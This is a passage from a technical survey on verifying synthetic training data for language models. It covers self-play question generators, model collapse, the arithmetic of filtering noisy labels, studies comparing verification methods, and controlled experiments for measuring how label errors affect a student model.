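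The filter lowers the valid share because it passes invalid questions more often than valid ones. Li and colleagues don't give the two pass rates, but suppose that 30% of valid questions and 51% of invalid ones pass. Bayes' rule then gives the valid share of what remains:

(0.395 × 0.30) / (0.395 × 0.30 + 0.605 × 0.51) = 0.1185 / 0.4271 ≈ 28%

Out of 1,000 questions, about 119 valid and 309 invalid ones would reach the solver. Any pair of pass rates that makes invalid questions 1.7 times as likely to pass as valid ones would give the same proportion of invalid questions.

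The bakery problem shows how this can happen. If the solver gets the complete problem right 9 times out of 10, the filter removes it because agreement is too high. If the problem leaves out how many rolls go in a bag, 5 of 10 attempts might use a dozen and the rest 6, 8 or 10. Agreement is 50%, so the filter keeps the problem and its label is a guess. The questioner also earns the full reward of 1 for this incomplete version and only 0.2 for the complete one, so training pushes it towards writing more incomplete problems. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) describes a related drift in systems that reward questions only by how often the solver succeeds. Their questions become artificially complex and stop being useful for training.

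Huang and colleagues described the filter as quality control, because very low agreement often means that a question is ambiguous. Removing it lowered their model's maths score from 49.1 to 47.4 and its general reasoning score from 31.2 to 26.7. The filter can help even though it leaves a higher share of invalid questions. It discards many easy valid questions along with some hopeless ones, and the solver may gain more from questions of medium difficulty than it loses from the higher share of invalid ones.

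Li and colleagues also classified 2,240 questions from the solver's training sets in the first five rounds. GPT-5.6-Sol judged 1,317 of them, or 59%, invalid for these reasons:

| What is wrong with the question | Share of the 1,317 |
| --- | --- |
| It contradicts itself | 29% |
| Nothing satisfies its conditions | 27% |
| It can be read in more than one way | 24% |
| It leaves out something the solver needs | 14% |
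| It is garbled or badly put together | 5% |
| Something else | 1% |

More than half of the invalid questions were therefore contradictory or unsolvable, which a reader may notice only after trying to solve them.

These figures depend on GPT-5.6-Sol's judgement, and Li and colleagues report no human estimate of how often the judge was wrong. The criteria for a valid question were strict, and the judge was instructed to reject open-ended questions and any it could not assess reliably. Sampling error can't explain the drop in the share of valid questions over five rounds, since the 95% intervals are about 70% to 82% for round one and 33% to 46% for round five. But the decline did not continue steadily, because 49.0% of the questions were valid in round ten.

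### What invalid questions do to the solver

To test whether invalid questions cause harm, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on two versions of a set of 1,273 questions. Both versions contained the same 766 valid questions. The other 507 were invalid in one version, and in the other GPT-5.6-Sol had repaired them while changing their difficulty as little as possible. The two models scored about the same early in training, but by the end the one trained with the invalid questions averaged 46.54 on seven maths tests and the one trained with the repaired questions averaged 49.91.

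The untrained model scored 46.17 on the same tests, so the version with invalid questions ended with almost no gain. The experiment doesn't show whether deleting the 507 questions would have worked as well as repairing them, because repair both removes bad examples and adds good ones, and no run used the 766 valid questions alone.

Li and colleagues then built R-Quest, a version of the loop that checks questions for validity and novelty. Before the first round, the solver trains on 1,943 questions that GPT-5.6-Sol has labelled, and learns to answer the valid ones and return "INVALID" for the rest. During the loop, the solver makes nine attempts at each new question. If most of them return "INVALID", the questioner loses reward and the loop drops the question. To check novelty, a frozen copy of the base model compares each question with eight others from the same batch. The questioner gets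 no reward for the question if any of the eight is the same kind of exercise with different numbers or wording.

Li and colleagues ran the loop for ten rounds with both kinds of feedback, with each kind alone and with neither.

| Feedback to the questioner | Best maths score in rounds 1 to 5 | Course over ten rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither (R-Zero) | 49.10 | Falls to 34.60 |
| Novelty only | 50.27 | Collapses in the later rounds |
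| Validity only | 51.02 | Declines mildly but stays above 46.17 |
| Both (R-Quest) | 51.64 | Reaches 51.92 in round ten |

Over the first five rounds, removing validity feedback lowered the score by only 1.4 points, and removing novelty feedback lowered it by 0.6. The difference was much clearer over ten rounds, when only the versions with validity feedback stayed above the untrained model.

The labels also stayed more accurate in R-Quest. In round ten, the majority answer was right for 54.7% of its valid questions, compared with 2.1% for R-Zero. Counting invalid questions too, about half of R-Quest's new questions had a correct label, compared with only about 1% of R-Zero's. Missing answers count as wrong, so R-Zero's figure may partly reflect attempts that never reached an answer. R-Quest's solver reached its best score in a round when nearly half the labels were wrong.

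The solver did not need to be a very good judge of validity. By round ten it rejected 86% of the invalid questions in a held-out set when it made one attempt at each, but its balanced accuracy of 72.9% implies that it also rejected about 40% of the valid ones. It did need to improve during training, though. When Li and colleagues froze the validity judge as it was before the first round, the best score was 49.93, slightly lower than with no validity feedback.

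GPT-5.6-Sol judged between 94.5% and 97.5% of R-Quest's questions valid in rounds four to ten. This test favours R-Quest, because the same model had supplied the labels that taught the solver to recognise invalid questions. The maths scores are better evidence, as they come from tests with their own answer keys. But a tenth of the solver's training data in each round came from the questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had labelled, including valid ones with reviewed answers. Some of R-Quest's stability may come from this outside data.

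Lai, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning*, had a questioner write integrals together with their solutions. A program differentiated each solution, and the questioner earned a reward only if the result matched the function being integrated. After three rounds, Qwen3-4B-Base solved 51.0% of competition-level integrals at the first attempt, up from 28.8%. R-Zero reached at most 31.9% on the same test, below the 38.8% from ordinary GRPO training without the loop.

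### Repeated questions

R-Zero penalises repetition, but differences in wording can easily weaken the penalty. It groups the questions in a batch by shared wording and penalises each question by its group's share of the batch. If 44 of 100 questions are the same exercise, the penalty for each should be 0.44. If differences in wording split them into 22 equal groups, the penalty is only 0.02. Li and colleagues found that the most common type of question in their sample from round five was spread over 22 groups. The five most common types made up 17% of the training questions in round one and 69% in round five.

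The penalty also does not cover repeats from earlier rounds. In *R-Diverse*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to compare R-Zero's new questions with the most similar ones from previous rounds. The share that repeated an earlier question rose from 71% to 84%, while the model's average maths score fell from 49.1 in round three to 42.9 in round five, about the same as its starting score.

R-Diverse keeps a record of past questions. It has a model turn each question into a short program that solves it, then compares the programs, so a puzzle about chickens and rabbits matches one about cars and wheels. The questioner loses reward when a question is similar to others from the same batch or any earlier round. The score rose in every round with these changes and no check on validity, reaching 52.6 in round five.

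This seems to conflict with R-Quest, where the version that had only novelty feedback collapsed late. The two systems measure novelty differently, but the length of the runs may matter more. Five rounds could be too few for the damage from invalid questions to outweigh the benefit of more varied ones. R-Diverse also mixes old questions into the solver's training data, and removing that step lowered its score by 1.4 points.

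Too much pressure for novelty can also hurt. If a type of exercise makes up a share p of the batch, a question of that type has a probability of about (1 − p)ᴷ of passing K random comparisons. For a type that makes up 20% of the batch, 17% of questions pass with R-Quest's usual eight comparisons and 3% pass with sixteen. Using sixteen comparisons reduced repetition further but lowered maths scores, perhaps because it also discouraged harder versions of familiar exercises.

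### Model collapse

The loss of variety in these loops resembles an effect researchers first studied in ordinary text and images. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each new model on text generated by the previous one, over several generations. They named the resulting decline model collapse. Models first lose the rare parts of the original data, and later produce output that has little variety and bears little resemblance to that data.

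Random sampling alone can make a kind of problem disappear from the training data. Suppose one kind makes up 0.1% of the problems a model writes. A random sample of 1,000 problems has a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of including none of that kind. A model trained only on that sample may stop producing such problems. If it does, and each later model trains only on the previous one's output, the later models will have no examples from which to relearn them.

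A dataset can lose most of its variety even when every label is correct, and an audit of the labels would not detect the loss. A varied dataset can also have wrong labels on 40% of its questions. R-Zero has both problems, so evaluating its data requires measuring label accuracy as well as variety, which can be measured by the share of questions that belong to the most common types.

Wrong labels and repetitive questions also need different remedies. Correcting the labels doesn't make the questions more varied. Adding varied human-written questions can restore missing topics, but the wrong labels already in the dataset still need to be corrected.

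Most work on preventing model collapse concerns variety and overall fit to the original data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, found that the outcome depends on whether developers keep old data. The researchers trained small language models on children's stories and had each model write the next dataset. Performance got worse with each generation when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or improved when the researchers kept both. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories, so the experiment shows the value of keeping the original data, even if a model wrote it.

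They also proved a version of this result for a simple linear model. If new data replaces old data, each round adds the same amount of error, and the total grows without limit. If the data accumulates, round i adds error in proportion to 1/i², because each new batch is a smaller share of the data. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 and so on never exceeds 1.65, so the total error stays bounded. However, *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) argues that accumulation alone can't make a model better over the rounds.

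Fresh real data can do more, though researchers disagree about how much is necessary. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) studies a model that estimates the mean and spread of a bell curve from a growing pool of real and generated points, without knowing which are which. The estimates eventually reach the right answer if each new batch contains a fixed share of real points, however small. If less than half of each batch is generated, they improve as fast as with real data alone, up to a constant factor, but improvement becomes extremely slow as the generated share approaches 100%. The guarantee concerns the long run, so it is of limited use to a developer who plans to run five rounds. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026), by contrast, cites evidence that small, fixed shares of real data are not enough, and concludes that preventing collapse takes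 more human data than earlier work implied.

The other main remedy is to select which generated data to train on. *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) reports that a model trained on 10 million unverified examples did worse than the model that generated them, but did better when the examples were selected accurately enough. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits and then retrained it 40 times on its own output. The digits became sharper when an outside verifier removed bad images, but degraded badly without one.

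Yi and colleagues also proved, for a linear model, that repeated selection pulls the student towards the information built into the verifier. If the verifier is biased, the early gains level off or reverse, and making it stricter changes only how fast the student reaches that point. R-Zero selects data using the solver's own votes, so it adds no outside information to correct the solver's mistakes.

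Human data has helped in a loop like R-Zero. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, used a collection of 232,000 questions from the web. They showed the questioner up to five as examples and included others in the solver's training data. With 5% of the collection, Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 56.7 on nine tests of maths and general reasoning, compared with 53.7 for R-Zero and 56.0 for a model trained on the whole collection. With Qwen3-4B-Base, the same method scored 50.7, above R-Zero's 48.2 but below the 54.3 from the whole collection. The added questions brought both new topics and answers from outside the loop, so these scores don't show which helped more.

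## Choosing a check: unverified against verified data

A check improves a dataset if wrong answers pass it much less often than correct ones. Some widely used checks barely meet that condition, and many also discard correct answers to hard questions. This helps explain why one large set of experiments found no clear benefit from filtering answers, while other experiments found gains of several points from better tests, repeated judging or human correction.

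### The arithmetic of a filter

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 question-answer pairs and a noise rate of 20%, so 8,000 labels are right and 2,000 are wrong. A check that passes 90% of the right pairs and 25% of the wrong ones keeps 7,200 right and 500 wrong. The filtered dataset has 7,700 pairs, and 6.5% of them are wrong. In general, if the noise rate is r, and a share c of the correct pairs and a share w of the wrong ones pass, then:

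noise rate after filtering = r × w / (r × w + (1 − r) × c)

The improvement depends on the ratio of w to c. A check that passes 70% of the right pairs and 63% of the wrong ones discards nearly a third of the dataset but lowers the noise rate only from 20% to 18.4%. A developer who knows only that it rejected 3,140 pairs could think the check is strict.

Running the first check twice would lower the noise rate to 1.9% if the two results were independent. They rarely are, because a model that accepts a wrong answer once is likely to accept it again.

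The losses may also fall mostly on hard questions. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 questions are hard, and 60% of their labels are wrong, compared with 10% for the other 8,000. The checker passes 95% of right answers to easy questions but only 45% of right answers to hard ones, perhaps because they are too difficult for it. It passes 25% of wrong answers in both groups.

| | Easy questions | Hard questions | All |
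| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right pairs before filtering | 7,200 | 800 | 8,000 |
| Right pairs kept | 6,840 | 360 | 7,200 |
| Wrong pairs before filtering | 800 | 1,200 | 2,000 |
| Wrong pairs kept | 200 | 300 | 500 |
| Noise rate after filtering | 2.8% | 45.5% | 6.5% |

The totals are the same as in the first example, including the loss of 10% of the right answers, so a developer who looked only at them would not see that the filter has removed 55% of the right answers to hard questions. Hard questions now make up 8.6% of the dataset instead of 20%, and almost half of those that remain still have wrong labels.

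When Fan and colleagues kept only traces with right answers, they lost many long attempts at hard problems, and the standard deviation of trace length fell from about 36,300 tokens to 8,300.

### What each check catches, misses and costs

| Check | What it catches best | What it tends to miss or wrongly reject | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Running code against tests | Code that crashes or gives wrong results | Misses bugs that no test covers; rejects good code if a test is wrong | Writing good tests |
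| Matching a trusted answer | Wrong final answers | Misses faulty reasoning that ends in the right answer; rejects right answers in an unexpected form | Low if an answer key exists, but new questions have none |
| Human review | Invalid questions and errors that models share | Misses subtle errors in hard subjects | Skilled time for every example |
| Majority vote | A model's occasional slips | Misses errors the model makes consistently, and some invalid questions | Many attempts per question |
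| LLM judge | Visible errors in facts or steps | Misses fluent errors and beliefs it shares with the teacher | One or more model calls per answer |
| Blind second answer | Errors that only one model makes | Misses errors both models make; rejects right answers that only the teacher can find | A full new answer per question |

To check an answer against a trusted one, a program has to find the final answer in the text and decide whether the two expressions are equal. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) warns that fixed rules can reject equivalent answers and that superficial cues can sway model judges. It recommends that dataset makers report the extraction program, checker version and filtering rule they used, along with known failures.

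The choice of checker can greatly change both the training data and a student's measured score. *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025), the paper on the OpenThoughts datasets, compares two ways of filtering the same maths answers. An LLM judge kept 114,000 examples, and the stricter Math-Verify program kept 83,000. The student trained on the larger set scored 89.0% on MATH-500, and the student trained on the smaller set scored 82.2%. The comparison doesn't separate the benefit of having more examples from the benefit of keeping right answers that Math-Verify had rejected. The second student's score also fell to 55.0% when the researchers used a different program to read its test answers.

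A solution can also match the reference answer despite flawed reasoning. Such solutions were knowingly left in *OpenMathInstruct-1* (2024), a dataset of 1.8 million maths solutions.

Developers can make this problem worse by showing the teacher the trusted answer in advance. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning traces that differed only in whether the model saw the right answer and a request to reach it before writing. The model and problems were the same, and every trace passed the same correctness filter, but training on the traces written with the answer in view sharply lowered accuracy. A trusted answer is therefore safer to use after the teacher has finished.

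When there is no trusted answer, developers often use a majority vote instead. For the forum problems in OpenMathReasoning, two models wrote up to 32 solutions per problem, and the developers removed those that did not reach the expected answer. According to *AIMO-2 Winning Solution* (2025), if they could not extract an answer from the forum, they used the models' most common answer as the expected one. In those cases the filter removes only solutions that disagree with the majority. A similar filter in R-Zero passed invalid questions more often than valid ones.

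OpenMathInstruct-2 found that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on a large dataset could tolerate up to 20% wrong solutions, and concluded that simple answer matching was good enough for selecting such data. This conclusion is reasonable for scattered mistakes in maths solutions, but it does not cover wrong labels in reinforcement learning or facts that a student model has no other way to check.

The same model can check an answer as an LLM judge or by answering the question blind, without seeing the proposed answer, but the two checks make different mistakes. A judge sees the proposed answer and may accept a plausible error. A model answering blind has to solve the problem itself, so it is harder to mislead, but it will disagree with right answers to problems it can't solve. If a developer discards the answers it disagrees with, the right answers lost are likely to be those to hard questions.

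### The OpenThoughts experiments

Guha and colleagues tested answer filters as part of more than 1,000 experiments on how to build reasoning data. DeepSeek-R1 wrote 63,200 answers in each of three subjects. For each filter, they drew 31,600 answers from those that passed and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on them. They also trained it on all 63,200 answers and on a random 31,600. The table gives the model's average score on eight tests of code, maths and science after each training run.

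| Answers used for training | Code data | Maths data | Science data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 63,200 | 42.2 | 41.9 | 38.3 |
| A random 31,600 | 39.8 | 41.6 | 36.5 |
| 31,600 that agreed with the majority | 41.3 | 41.0 | 35.7 |
| 31,600 that GPT-4o mini judged correct | 40.7 | 40.0 | 35.6 |
| 31,600 from the best other filter | 42.3 | 41.1 | 37.5 |

The best of the other filters did not check correctness. The best one for science, for example, kept the longest answers to each question. The best one for code was a simple classifier trained to prefer answers like DeepSeek-R1's over answers like a weaker model's.

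Guha and colleagues left their final dataset, OpenThoughts3, unfiltered because no filter clearly beat using all the answers. That comparison is the relevant one for a developer who already has the answers. But the unfiltered set was twice as large, so the filters may still have improved the data.

Comparing each filter with the random half removes that advantage. For code, the majority filter raised the score by 1.5 points and the GPT-4o mini filter raised it by 0.9. For maths and science, both filters lowered the scores by 0.6 to 1.6 points. Each score has a standard error of about half a point, which reflects variation between repeated tests but not between training runs, so most of these differences could be due to chance. GPT-4o mini is also a much weaker reasoner than DeepSeek-R1 and may have judged DeepSeek-R1's answers poorly.

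Verification seemed to hurt a smaller model and help a larger one in an experiment that Guha and colleagues report in an appendix. They trained models on an earlier dataset, OpenThoughts-114K, and on a version of it made without answer checks. In the original dataset, all the maths, code and puzzle answers had passed a check, but the science answers were unchecked. At 7 billion parameters, the average score was 41.9 with verified data and 45.0 with unverified data. At 32 billion, it was 64.5 with verified data and 62.1 with unverified data.

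Wrong answers may not explain this pattern. In the detailed scores, the largest difference at both sizes was in science, where verification lowered the small model's score by 5.0 points and raised the large one's by 3.2. But the check had not removed any science examples, so the number of examples, the balance of subjects or chance must account for at least part of the result.

Guha and colleagues also tried filtering code data with model-written tests. GPT-4o mini wrote a test for each answer that contained Python, and the researchers trained one student on 16,000 examples that passed the filter and another on 16,000 random examples. The student trained on filtered examples did worse on all three coding benchmarks. On LiveCodeBench, it scored 36.0%, compared with 38.5% for the other student.

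### The Cohere study of code

Better tests gave a different result. *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI company Cohere, compared ways of checking synthetic solutions to programming problems. For each one, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 70,000 synthetic examples plus a fixed set of other data, and averaged the results of three runs. The model DeepSeek-V3 normally wrote the problems, solutions and tests.

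They began with three ways of prompting for tests:

- For minimal tests, the model saw only the problem.
- For structured tests, it also saw a solution and the minimal tests, and wrote new ones for unusual inputs and neglected parts of the logic.
- For contrastive tests, it saw several solutions and had to write tests that at least one of them would fail.

Replacing minimal tests with structured ones raised pass@1 by an average of 3 points across six collections of programming problems. Contrastive tests raised it by about 1 more point. The number of examples was the same each time, so the gain did not come from more data.

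Requiring two tests of the same kind instead of one raised pass@1 by 3 points, but requiring three or four lowered it again. The stricter filters disproportionately removed problems that an LLM judge had rated as harder.

Mistakes in the tests can produce this pattern. Suppose each test wrongly fails a correct solution 10% of the time on easy problems and 30% of the time on hard ones. With one test, 90% of correct solutions to easy problems pass, compared with 70% for hard problems. If a solution must pass four independent tests, those rates fall to 66% (0.9⁴) and 24% (0.7⁴). The extra tests also catch more wrong solutions, but beyond some point the loss of hard problems can outweigh that benefit.

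Gureja and colleagues tested the value of hard problems separately. One training set had 40% hard problems and 20% easy ones, and another had the reverse. Training on the harder set gave a pass@1 about 6 points higher, twice the gain from structured tests, even though solutions had to pass only 60% of their tests to qualify.

Lowering the pass mark is another way to keep hard problems. In most programming languages, accepting solutions that passed 60% to 80% of their tests worked better than accepting only those that passed every test. On LBPP, a difficult set of problems, lowering the pass mark from 100% to 70% raised the score by about 1 point with structured tests but lowered it by half a point with minimal ones. Overall, the paper reports a gain of 2 to 4 points from relaxed pass marks or LLM judging.

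The LLM judges selected solutions without running any code. Student models trained on solutions chosen by GPT-4.1 mini or Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about as well as those trained on solutions that passed structured tests. Yet the two judges' selections overlapped by only 49%, and each overlapped by about 33% with the solutions selected by the structured tests. So quite different sets of solutions can be about equally good for training.

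### What people found in the model-written tests

Gureja and colleagues also had programmers review 300 Python examples, 200 that had passed minimal tests and 100 that had failed them. Junior programmers assessed the tests and wrote more, and two senior programmers reviewed their work. Only 21% of the model-written test sets were both correct and complete. Another 53.6% were correct but incomplete, usually because they missed cases a solution should handle.

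The tests had also rejected many good solutions, since 49% of the rejected ones passed the junior programmers' tests. Cohen's kappa was 0.07 between the model-written and expert tests, barely above chance, and 0.77 between the junior and senior programmers' tests. Minimal tests are therefore probably similar to the check that passes 70% of right answers and 63% of wrong ones, which shrinks a dataset without much reducing its share of wrong answers.

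Correct code still made better training data. Gureja and colleagues found 41,000 problems for which they had one solution that passed most of its tests (85% on average) and one that failed most of them (passing 5% on average). Training on the mostly passing solutions raised pass@1 by 3 points compared with training on the mostly failing ones. Both sets covered the same problems, so differences in difficulty can't explain the gap. Some of the failing solutions were probably right, so the true benefit of correctness may be larger.

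In the same study, student models trained on synthetic solutions scored within 1 point of those trained on human-written solutions to the same problems. For this kind of data, who wrote the solution seems to matter less than whether it works and how hard the problem is.

### How both results can hold

The possible gain from filtering is often small. In the Cohere experiment, replacing solutions that nearly always failed with ones that mostly passed raised the score by 3 points. If harm rises in proportion to the noise rate, removing all the errors from a dataset that is 20% wrong would gain about 0.6 points. That is close to the standard error of a single score in the OpenThoughts experiments, so a gain of this size could easily have gone undetected there. The estimate is rough, and too low for errors that follow a pattern, but it is consistent with the small harm Yu and colleagues found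 when they trained student models entirely on wrong maths traces.

A filter can easily lower the student's score by more than 0.6 points if it changes the mix of questions. Gureja and colleagues found a 6-point difference between a set rich in hard problems and one rich in easy ones. A check that removes most errors but also many hard problems could therefore make the student worse.

The quality of the tests also differed. The GPT-4o mini tests that didn't help in the OpenThoughts work were more like Cohere's minimal tests than its structured ones. Gureja and colleagues cite that failure as a sign that simple or rigid checks can miss what makes data useful. Their own results support this, since better tests on the same kind of data led to a gain of 3 points.

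The case for checking is stronger in reinforcement learning, where the label determines which attempts training rewards. *S³-R1* (2026) used reinforcement learning to teach a model to search for information and answer questions in steps. Adding hard synthetic questions without the final verification step gave a worse model than adding verified ones. But a model trained only on the verified synthetic questions made no progress, and the best results came from mixing them with the original data.

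### When the teacher is also the student

Filtering may matter more when a model trains on its own answers. A model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers can learn from most of them, checked or not, because DeepSeek-R1 is much stronger. Without a stronger teacher, most of what a model can learn has to come from selecting its better attempts.

*Self-Verified Distillation* gives some evidence for this. Qwen3-4B answered questions from OpenThoughts up to eight times each and checked its own answers in three stages. First it reconstructed the question from the answer and compared it with the original. Then it checked the facts and logic, and finally whether the answer was correct. The strictest version repeated each stage five times and rejected an answer if any check failed.

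Training on unfiltered answers to coding questions lowered the model's score, while training on checked answers raised its scores on two sets of coding problems by 3.9 and 4.4 points. The unfiltered set had more examples, so the gain didn't come from having more data. However, the paper also cites Simple Self-Distillation, which improved code generation by training a model on its own raw output.

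The form of the check mattered too. On two maths competitions, the three-stage check raised the average score by 8.4 points, compared with 4.9 points for simply asking whether the answer was correct, also repeated five times. The extra stages may catch errors that the simpler check misses, such as a good solution to a slightly different problem.

Strict checking worked only when there were enough attempts per question, because requiring more unanimous verdicts could otherwise leave too little data. The largest setting, with eight attempts and five verdicts per stage, gave the best maths results, but it needs up to 160 checking calls per question, or up to 8.5 million for the 53,125 maths questions. The developer makes these calls only once, since the trained model answers each new question in a single attempt.

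*Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, a theoretical paper from October 2026, gives one reason why varied attempts help. It studies a linear formula with d coefficients, fitted to n real examples. The formula generates new examples, with random noise of typical size σ added to its predictions. A perfect checker accepts an example if its value is within δ of the truth, and the formula is then refitted to the accepted examples. If enough of them pass and all the coefficients can change, the error left over from the first fit is, up to a constant factor:

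inherited error ≈ (d/n) × min(1, (δ/σ)⁴)

Before refitting, this error is about d/n. If the checker's tolerance is half the size of the noise, the error falls to about d/(16n). If the noise is smaller than the tolerance, this reduction does not occur.

For example, suppose the model's typical answer to the bakery problem is 199, the right answer is 209, and the checker accepts anything within 5 of 209. If the model's attempts range from 180 to 220, those between 204 and 214 pass, and training on them moves its typical answer towards 209. If every attempt is between 198 and 200, none pass. The checker then accepts answers only to other questions, which the model already answers well, so training changes little.

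In the theory, a stricter check can also increase the error. Many fine-tuning methods save compute by updating only some of a model's parameters and freezing the others, so errors in the frozen ones remain. In the linear version, tightening the check at first reduces the total error but later raises it, because too few accepted examples remain to average out the effect of the frozen coefficients. The theory also leaves out the mistakes real checkers make, so developers can't use its formula to choose a pass mark. It does support collecting several varied attempts before applying a strict check.

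Filtering can also help less when a stronger model generates the data. *CuratorKIT* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on data generated by models of three sizes, with and without two quality filters, and scored the fine-tuned model's answers from 0 to 1 by their word overlap with reference answers. Filtering raised the score by 0.016 when the smallest model generated the data, but by only 0.003 with either of the larger ones. Switching from the smallest generator to the largest, without filtering, raised it by 0.051, so replacing the smallest generator helped more on this task than filtering its output.

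### What human data adds

In *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, Ashok and May (2024) used GPT-3.5 to write training examples for four datasets on checking claims and four on answering questions about a text. They kept the number of examples fixed and replaced more and more of the human ones with synthetic ones. Performance fell only slightly until about 90% of the data was synthetic, then dropped considerably as the remaining human examples were replaced.

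They then looked more closely at the last few percent, mostly with training sets of 5,000 examples. Models trained on 125 human examples and 4,875 synthetic ones consistently did better than those trained on synthetic examples alone. In another test, adding 200 human examples helped as much as adding at least ten times as many synthetic ones.

On WANLI, it took more than 17,000 synthetic examples to match the benefit of 200 human ones. So human examples would be the better purchase if each cost less than about 85 times as much as a synthetic one. Ashok and May give the ratio as 73 and state the comparison backwards. For a dataset of questions about fairy tales, they estimate 200,000 synthetic examples, but they got this number by extending a fitted curve and advise against taking such numbers literally.

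The "human" examples in WANLI are model-written ones that people filtered and relabelled, so its result comes closer than those from the other seven datasets to comparing human-checked synthetic data with unchecked data. It doesn't isolate the effect of wrong labels, because a different model wrote the unchecked examples.

The other datasets have a similar limitation. The test questions came from the same sources as the human training examples, so those examples also taught the student what the test questions would be like. The synthetic questions were longer and copied more wording from the source text, so some of the benefit of human data may come from its closer match to the style of the test questions.

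Newer generators may also have narrowed the gap. *Better as Generators Than Classifiers* (2026) studied models that write training data for classifying text in languages with few examples. Training on synthetic data from the Gemma and Qwen models gave results within 2% of training on human data.

Human checking can still help far more when the original labels are very poor. When Zhu and Kang corrected database queries by hand, the gain was at least 5.7 points, but more than half of the examples needed correction. A cleaner dataset would probably gain less.

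A developer who can't afford to have people check every pair can use a small human-labelled sample to choose an automatic check. In the 10,000-pair example, a random sample of 500 pairs would contain about 400 right and 100 wrong. If 25 of the 100 wrong pairs passed a check, the 95% interval for w would be about 17% to 34%. If c were 90%, the noise rate after filtering would be about 5% to 9%. The developer can also use the same 500 labels to compare several checks, and to see how many right answers to hard questions each would discard, before paying to run one on the full dataset.

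## Testing whether the errors matter for a given model

The most direct way to find out whether a dataset's errors harm a student model is to train it on the data with and without them. Comparing filtered with unfiltered data can't settle this, because filtering also changes the number and difficulty of the examples. Small differences in the results can also be due to chance, as a 3-point gap between two students easily could be on a test of 500 questions.

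### Four training runs

A developer can separate these effects by training the same student, with the same settings, on four datasets:

- the full unverified set
- the filtered set
- a random subset of the full set, as large as the filtered set
- the full set with its errors repaired

| Pair | What stays the same | What differs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full and repaired | Quantity and difficulty | Errors |
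| Full and random | Noise rate and difficulty, on average | Quantity |
| Filtered and random | Quantity | Errors and difficulty |
| Filtered and repaired | Both have few errors, if the filter works | Quantity and difficulty |
| Full and filtered | Only the source | Errors, quantity and difficulty |

In the earlier example, 20% of 10,000 pairs have wrong labels, and a filter keeps 7,700 pairs, 6.5% of them wrong. Suppose the student scores 80.0% with the full set, 79.0% with the filtered set, 78.5% with the random subset and 83.0% with the repaired set. The errors lower the score by 3 points, the difference between the full and repaired sets. A developer who ran only the full and filtered sets would see a 1-point loss from filtering and might conclude that the errors are harmless. The filter cut the error rate by about two thirds, so if harm is proportional to the error rate, the filtered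 set should have scored about 2 points higher than the random subset. It scored only 0.5 points higher, probably because the filter also discarded useful hard questions.

Matching the examples tests this last explanation more directly. *A Controlled Synthetic Benchmark for Educational Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) formed 3,441 pairs of synthetic reviews, with one review in each pair faithful to its specification and the other not. The two reviews in a pair had the same topics, mix of opinions, length band and formality. Training on the faithful reviews gave better results with all three random seeds.

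Comparing against a random subset of the same size matters too. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained a model to reason in Greek on 62,562 examples, on the 15,607 with the best-structured reasoning, and on a random 15,607. The scores were 69.5, 69.5 and 69.0 respectively. Without the random subset, the selection method would seem to have found the most valuable quarter of the data. A single random subset can score well by luck, so it is worth drawing several. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026), scores varied about as much between random subsets as between training seeds.

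Results can also differ between student models. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) tested a filter that removed 244 of 1,000 examples to prevent misalignment. On two models, the filter worked better than removing 244 examples at random, but on GPT-4.1 it worked worse. The test should therefore use the model the developer plans to train.

The repaired set takes the most work to make of the four, and published comparisons often lack it, though Zhu and Kang did test original database queries against corrected ones. If a dataset is too large to repair, the developer can run the experiment on a random sample of a few thousand examples. This may overstate the harm, since Khan and Misri found that errors did more harm when data was scarce. Repairs should change as little as possible. If a stronger model rewrites every faulty answer in its own style, the student may improve because of the style rather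 than the corrections. To reduce this problem, the developer can have the same model rewrite some correct answers and use those rewrites in both the full and repaired sets.

Training time needs similar care, because a smaller set means fewer updates to the student when the number of passes through the data is fixed, as *Model-Aware Data Selection from In-and-Out Information Interplay* (2026) points out. To check how much this mattered, Khan and Misri trained on 5% of their data for 54 passes instead of 4, matching the number of updates for the full set. Accuracy rose by 1.9 points, which closed only 15% of the gap to the full set and could have been due to chance. But the average gap between the student's confidence and its accuracy grew from 6.7 to 20.6 points.

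### The test set

Someone other than the teacher must write and check the test questions. Otherwise a student that has learned the teacher's mistakes will get credit for repeating them.

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and the teacher mislabelled 50 of them. The student trained on the full set gets 800 of the other 950 right. On the 50 mislabelled questions, it repeats the teacher's error 40 times and answers correctly 5 times. The student trained on the repaired set gets 810 of the 950 right, and on the 50 it repeats the teacher's error 5 times and answers correctly 40 times. The faulty labels reverse the ranking, because the first student scores 84.0% to the second's 81.5% against the teacher's labels, but 80.5% to 85.0% against the correct answers.

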